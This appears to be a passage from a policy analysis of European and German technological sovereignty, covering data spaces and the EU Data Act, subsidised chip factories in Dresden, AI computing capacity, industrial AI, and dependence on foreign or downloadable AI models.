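Catena-X, the car industry's data space, uses similar connectors for a different purpose. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to trace parts, calculate the carbon footprint of components and plan production. SAP, BMW, Bosch and Siemens were among its founders in 2021.

The companies in Catena-X already do business with one another, which makes commitment easier. A carmaker can require its suppliers to take part, and EU rules such as the battery passport oblige companies to collect some of the data. Small suppliers may feel they have little choice, and they risk revealing more about their production to a powerful customer than they would like. Catena-X comes closer than MDS to the industrial data space that Kagermann and his co-authors wanted, partly because some of its members can put pressure on others.

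### Voluntary sharing and the EU Data Act

The EU has since made some data sharing compulsory. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, people and companies that own, rent or lease a connected product, such as a car or a machine tool, can demand the data its use generates. They can also have it sent to another company, such as an independent garage. The manufacturer may generally charge that company reasonable compensation and can insist that trade secrets be protected. The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product.

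The garage example shows why voluntary sharing is sometimes not enough. Many carmakers and their dealers compete with independent garages for repairs, so they have a reason to withhold data, and a garage has little to offer in return. Ecomento (2021) reported that the German garage and dealer association demanded independent, direct access to vehicle data before a government summit in August 2021. According to Bundesregierung's *6. Spitzengespräch der Konzertierten Aktion Mobilität*, the participants welcomed the launch of MDS but agreed only to keep talking about access to vehicle data.

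Germany's transport ministry wanted specific duties for transport data. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Bereitstellung und Nutzung von Mobilitätsdaten* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024), it argued that modern transport services require enough data of good quality. The cabinet's later version exempted historical occupancy figures for buses and other services. Bitkom welcomed this exemption in its *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung für ein Mobilitätsdatengesetz* (2024) because such figures are especially sensitive for competition. Bitkom (2025) objected to another bill, calling a duty to supply data free of charge and without restriction disproportionate. It also asked how this duty would fit with the Data Act's rules on payment.

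Bitkom also opposes new duties more broadly, arguing that companies already face overlapping ones, including duties on batteries, vehicle emissions and renewable energy, each of which costs money to meet. It wants governments to identify a concrete use and weigh its benefits against the costs before they compel anyone to share. This is sensible, but it favours companies that already hold data, because nobody can demonstrate the benefits of a service that a start-up has not been able to build.

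The Data Act also does more than MDS to meet the 2021 paper's second condition. Under the Act, companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, may not receive data through a user's request. They can still buy data under a voluntary contract, so the protection is weakest in the kind of marketplace that Kagermann and his co-authors recommended.

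The Data Act is less useful for training AI on data from many companies. A garage needs data only from the car it is repairing, and the owner can request it. A start-up that wants to train a model on data from a million cars would need a very large number of owners to request their data, or a contract with the carmakers. The law may still make such a contract easier to get. If rivals and garages can obtain some of the data through customers, a carmaker gains less by withholding it and has more reason to sell.

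## Public and private investment in chips, computing power and AI

Even a company with plenty of data needs chips to process it. The 2021 paper, which appeared during a chip shortage that affected many industries, covers chips in more detail than any other case. Kagermann and his colleagues thought Europe was unlikely to catch up in every kind of chip and would waste money trying, so they asked which kinds mattered most.

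### Which chips to make

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means that more transistors fit on the same area. The three authors write that only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea could make chips at 5 nanometres and below, and they advise against trying to catch up with these two companies. Cars, mobile base stations and networked machines often need chips that are cheap, use little power, last for years or do one special job, and the authors consider 12 to 28 nanometres good enough for these chips.

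Europe was short of factories for these chips too. GlobalFoundries had one in Dresden, but it belonged to Abu Dhabi and, in the authors' view, had not been making what European industry needed. They made four main proposals:

1. Governments should examine the case for a new European-owned foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, at 20 to 60 nanometres.
2. The Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) for microelectronics, a joint subsidy programme, should have enough money and reach decisions much faster.
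3. Public procurement should create demand for new kinds of chip.
4. Decisions on state aid should take the world market as their frame of reference, instead of the EU's internal market.

The foundry would start with public money, from the EU or a group of member states, and draw on companies with experience from the first IPCEI. It would then become a private business that could compete internationally. This order makes sense because a new chip factory costs billions before it has many customers and usually produces a lot of faulty chips at first. A subsidy can cover those early losses, but if the factory's costs stay higher than those in Taiwan, it will need another subsidy for its next generation of machines. The three authors do not discuss how a government would distinguish early losses from a lasting cost disadvantage.

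They also wanted specialised chips that Europe could bargain with, as it already can with ASML's lithography machines. Even TSMC and Samsung need these machines, and ASML relies on the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf.

Europe needs different chips for bargaining power than for supply, though. A European factory improves supply even if ten factories in Asia make the same chips, but it gives Europe bargaining power only if other countries cannot easily buy them elsewhere.

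### What Germany has built since

Three large projects in Dresden fit the proposals at least in part.

| Project | Owner | Products | Total cost | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | Chips at 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres for cars and industry | Over €10 billion | €5 billion |
| Smart Power Fab | Infineon | Power and analogue chips | €5 billion | About €1 billion |
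| Foundry expansion | GlobalFoundries | Chips made to customers' designs | €1.1 billion | €495 million |

ESMC comes closest to the proposed foundry, but Europeans do not control it. TSMC announced that it would run the factory and own most of it. The three European shareholders, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, all supplied interviewees for the 2021 paper, so companies that helped to shape the advice now own part of a subsidised factory.

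Germany obtained some of the benefits of ownership by other means. According to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024), any customer can place orders, small companies and universities get special access, and ESMC must give priority to crisis-relevant products in an emergency. ESMC will also share unexpectedly high profits with Germany. These terms would help in a shortage, but less so if Europe fell out with TSMC, because the factory would struggle to run for long without TSMC's knowledge of the manufacturing process.

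ESMC adds almost nothing to Europe's bargaining power, since TSMC can make the same kinds of chip in Taiwan. A smaller grant to Carl Zeiss may add more. The European Commission's *Commission approves €288 million German State aid for first-of-a-kind facilities* reports that Germany won approval in 2026 to give the company €222 million for a plant that will make chip-production equipment. Zeiss is hard to replace in the supply chain for advanced chips, so it is a better example of what the three authors had in mind.

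Infineon's German-owned factory opened in July 2026, several months early, with money from the Chips Act and the second microelectronics IPCEI, according to Evertiq's *Infineon opens 5 billion Smart Power Fab in Dresden* (2026). Its customers include AI data centres, which need power chips as well as processors. Public money covered about a fifth of the cost, compared with nearly half at ESMC and 45 per cent at GlobalFoundries (the last figure is from heise online's *Globalfoundries receives 495 million euros for foundry expansion*). GlobalFoundries will adapt technology from the same IPCEI, according to Evertiq's *EU approves €623 million German aid for two chip fabs* (2025), so the programme has contributed to production much as the three authors hoped.

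Their request for speed was less successful. TSMC announced its Dresden plan in August 2023, and the European Commission approved the aid a year later. The shell was finished in September 2026, and ESMC's president said it was on schedule and within budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026). Die Sachsen News' *ESMC feiert Richtfest für neue Dresdner Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026) reports that production should start in 2027, which would be six years after the 2021 paper.

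State aid rules still focus mainly on Europe. When the European Commission approved the ESMC subsidy, it examined the effect on competition within the EU and noted that Europe had no comparable factory. A company can pass this test with technology that has been common in Taiwan for years. The proposed change was therefore less necessary than the authors thought, at least for kinds of factory that Europe does not yet have.

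The advice not to pursue leading-edge chipmaking has held up fairly well. Silicon UK's *EU Approves Germany's €920m Aid For Infineon Plant* notes that Intel planned a far more advanced factory in Magdeburg but paused the project in 2024. Intel later dropped it. This shows the danger of basing a national plan on one company, though it doesn't prove that nobody could have built such a factory in Germany, since Intel had financial troubles of its own.

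The EU has a broader goal of a 20 per cent share of the world chip market by 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) calls this target "overly ambitious" and highly unlikely to be met. The European Commission forecasts that the share will rise from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to 11.7 per cent in 2030, according to EUbusiness. That would be a poor result for the EU's strategy but is a weak test of Kagermann's, because he and his co-authors cared about which chips Europe could make and never proposed a target market share.

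The first Chips Act helped to mobilise over €52 billion in public and private investment, according to AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) reports that the European Commission now aims for another €120 billion for semiconductors, but notes that such figures are mostly targets for mobilising investment, not money that governments have already agreed to spend.

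### Computing power for AI

Kagermann and colleagues also wanted industry to command the whole production chain for AI. Taken literally, this conflicts with their advice that Europe not chase leading-edge chips, because large AI models are trained on those chips. A competitive AI data centre cannot run on the 28-nanometre chips that are good enough for a car.

As part of their answer, they proposed virtual AI computing centres, in which European companies would link their computers and use them jointly. They wanted political support for this, especially on competition law, since rivals that buy and run computers together could also coordinate in ways that harm customers.

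If ten manufacturers each own 100 AI processors and need them only one day in ten, they can take turns, so that each uses all 1,000 on its day without buying more. This would suit a company that occasionally retrains an inspection model, but not one that trains a very large model, which needs thousands of processors in constant, fast communication for weeks. Sharing only makes better use of processors the companies have already bought, so it does not provide the "unlimited" computing resources that the three authors promised them.

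Deutsche Telekom took a more conventional route in November 2025, when it announced an industrial AI cloud in Munich with the American chip company Nvidia. The project, of about €1 billion, includes up to 10,000 Nvidia processors and software from SAP. Manufacturers rent what they need from one operator, so they don't have to pool machines with their rivals. A German company runs the data centre, which reduces the legal risks of using an American cloud provider, but the processors are American. The US government could block the next delivery, though it could not easily stop chips already in Munich from working.

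The EU's InvestAI initiative aims for €200 billion, some of it for "AI gigafactories", according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*. Binnig, Peters and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Cybernation Deutschland* that each gigafactory should have at least 100,000 specialised processors, ten times as many as the Munich project, and would probably cost €3 billion to €5 billion. More European data centres of this size would also mean more orders for Nvidia unless Europe develops its own processors.

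### Industrial AI and fault-free production

In their 2022 article, Kagermann and Wahlster called for a major investment in industrial AI, meaning AI used in making and running physical products, but did not name a sum. They thought the first wave of digitalisation, which made factory data available, was largely complete, and that AI should now interpret the data and act on them. Their main example was fault-free production.

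Most factories check a product when it is finished, and workers may then have to take a faulty one apart. Kagermann and Wahlster would replace this single check with many small ones. On a line that assembles gearboxes, it might work like this:

1. Cameras and wearable sensors record each step taken by workers and robots.
2. AI compares the step with a digital twin, a virtual model of the gearbox and its assembly.
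3. If a screw is missing, the system alerts the worker at once, explains the mistake and shows a checklist for correcting it.
4. The worker fits the screw before anyone closes the housing.

Good factories make few mistakes, so there may be too few real examples of mistakes to train the AI. Kagermann and Wahlster would add simulated ones. False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. On a line with 10,000 steps a day, a system that wrongly flags one step in a hundred would interrupt the work a hundred times a day. Whether the investment pays off depends on both this error rate and how many faults the AI finds, and Kagermann and Wahlster don't estimate either.

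They hoped that high quality would let European manufacturers compete with lower-wage countries. This is a reasonable aim, but a factory in China can install the same cameras and software. The advantage would last only if European companies kept improving the AI faster than their competitors, or had production knowledge that others could not copy.

### Does Germany need its own frontier models?

Both of Kagermann's texts predate the spread of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. These models now write software, read technical documents and carry out long tasks on their own. If Europe has to rent the best ones from abroad, its strength in industrial AI may be worth less than he expected.

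Binnig and colleagues, seven German computer scientists, therefore want Germany to build its own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They argue that most modern AI applications are adaptations of a general model, and that whoever controls that model can harm every application built on it by raising the price, restricting access or changing how other software connects to it. They reject specialising in such adaptations, which they say would repeat Germany's earlier mistakes in computing. One of the seven, Michael Waidner, was interviewed for the 2021 paper.

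They want at least two gigafactories in Germany by the end of 2030, the first by the end of 2028, along with ten or more regional centres. The goal is technological leadership by 2030. They argue that Germany will have to spend the money anyway, either on its own infrastructure or on American or Chinese suppliers.

This last argument is weaker than it sounds. A company that rents a model can switch when a better one appears, but a government that has built one must pay for it even if nobody wants to use it. Two gigafactories would cost up to €10 billion, while the seven authors estimate that the United States invests several hundred billion euros in AI every year. Leadership by 2030 looks out of reach on that budget. A decent model that Europe could fall back on looks achievable, and that seems to be the better reason to build one.

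In *AI in Europe*, Wahlster argues for the industrial focus. He expects small language models to serve industry better than giant ones because they are cheaper, use far less energy and make fewer things up within their specialist field. They could learn from measurements, tables and process models, which German companies have plenty of. A small model can also run on a computer inside the factory, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. The argument is strong for tasks like checking welds, which don't require broad knowledge.

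His evidence for small models in general is less convincing. He points to the Tiny Recursive Model, which beat many large language models on reasoning tests with seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But it was built for puzzles and cannot read a maintenance manual, and the best large models have since scored far higher on such tests.

Kristian Kersting, another of the seven authors, has supported both sides of the dispute. On the Plattform Lernende Systeme page, he argues against relying on sheer size and for "reasonable" AI that combines several methods and uses fewer resources. The two positions are compatible, since Germany could try to build general models more efficiently. But American companies can also adopt an efficient method and run it on many more chips.

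Kagermann and Wahlster's goals also call for more than small models. They wanted industrial AI that could learn from technical documents and from conversations with experienced workers, and general-purpose models are now the obvious starting point for both. A small model may be enough to spot a missing screw, but using ten years of repair reports to find out why screws keep going missing is a different kind of task. A company that doesn't use the best general models for that task may fall behind one that does.

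### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government can quickly cut off access to such models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

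For European users, this was close to the case that Kagermann and his co-authors had in mind when they asked for access that is secure "also in times of crisis". Companies that relied on either model lost access to it for 19 days, and neither a contract with Anthropic nor a data centre in Frankfurt could prevent this. A factory with a small inspection model on its own computers could have carried on as before, but engineers who used one of the withdrawn models to program robots would have had to find a substitute.

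They could still find one, because the order applied to a single company and other American models remained available. Choice between suppliers, the 2021 paper's main test of sovereignty, therefore helped, but it would have failed if Washington had restricted all American suppliers at once. The same Lawfare analysis reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, so the risk was not confined to Anthropic. A customer worried about government orders is much more secure with three suppliers in different countries than with three in the same country.

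Inspection and encryption, the 2021 paper's remedies for dependence on foreign chips, don't transfer well to AI models. A customer cannot inspect a model that stays on the supplier's computers, and the model normally has to process the customer's text unencrypted. Using ASML's machines as leverage would also be too slow for a three-week interruption, since chipmakers can keep using the machines they already have.

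### Downloadable models

Companies can protect themselves from a sudden withdrawal by downloading a model and running it on their own computers or at a European provider, because the supplier can't take the copy back. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in December 2026 the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American downloadable model was about six months behind. A three-month lag matters little to many factories, which may take longer than that to test new software.

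This restores a good deal of choice and costs much less than building a frontier model. A manufacturer can adapt the model to its own data, move it between providers and keep a working version for years. But it still depends on someone else for the next version, and a model that is three months behind today could fall two years behind if its developer stops publishing.

A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which develops Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power. A European company that switches to Kimi to avoid American export controls would therefore still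 feel their effects later.

Kagermann and his co-authors had already noticed a milder form of this dependence in 2021, when they warned that Google's free AI software, TensorFlow, tied developers more closely to Google and gave the company an early view of new trends and uses. A downloaded model gives its developer less information, because it can run without a connection to the developer's computers. But it is harder to check than TensorFlow, because nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way engineers read code, and tests may miss a weakness that appears only under rare conditions.

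A factory can limit this risk by keeping the model away from its machine controls and having people review the model's code. European developers also offer downloadable models, including France's Mistral and Germany's Teuken-7B, which would let a company avoid depending on Chinese releases. They are less capable than the best Chinese models, so a manufacturer has to decide how much performance to give up for a European supplier.
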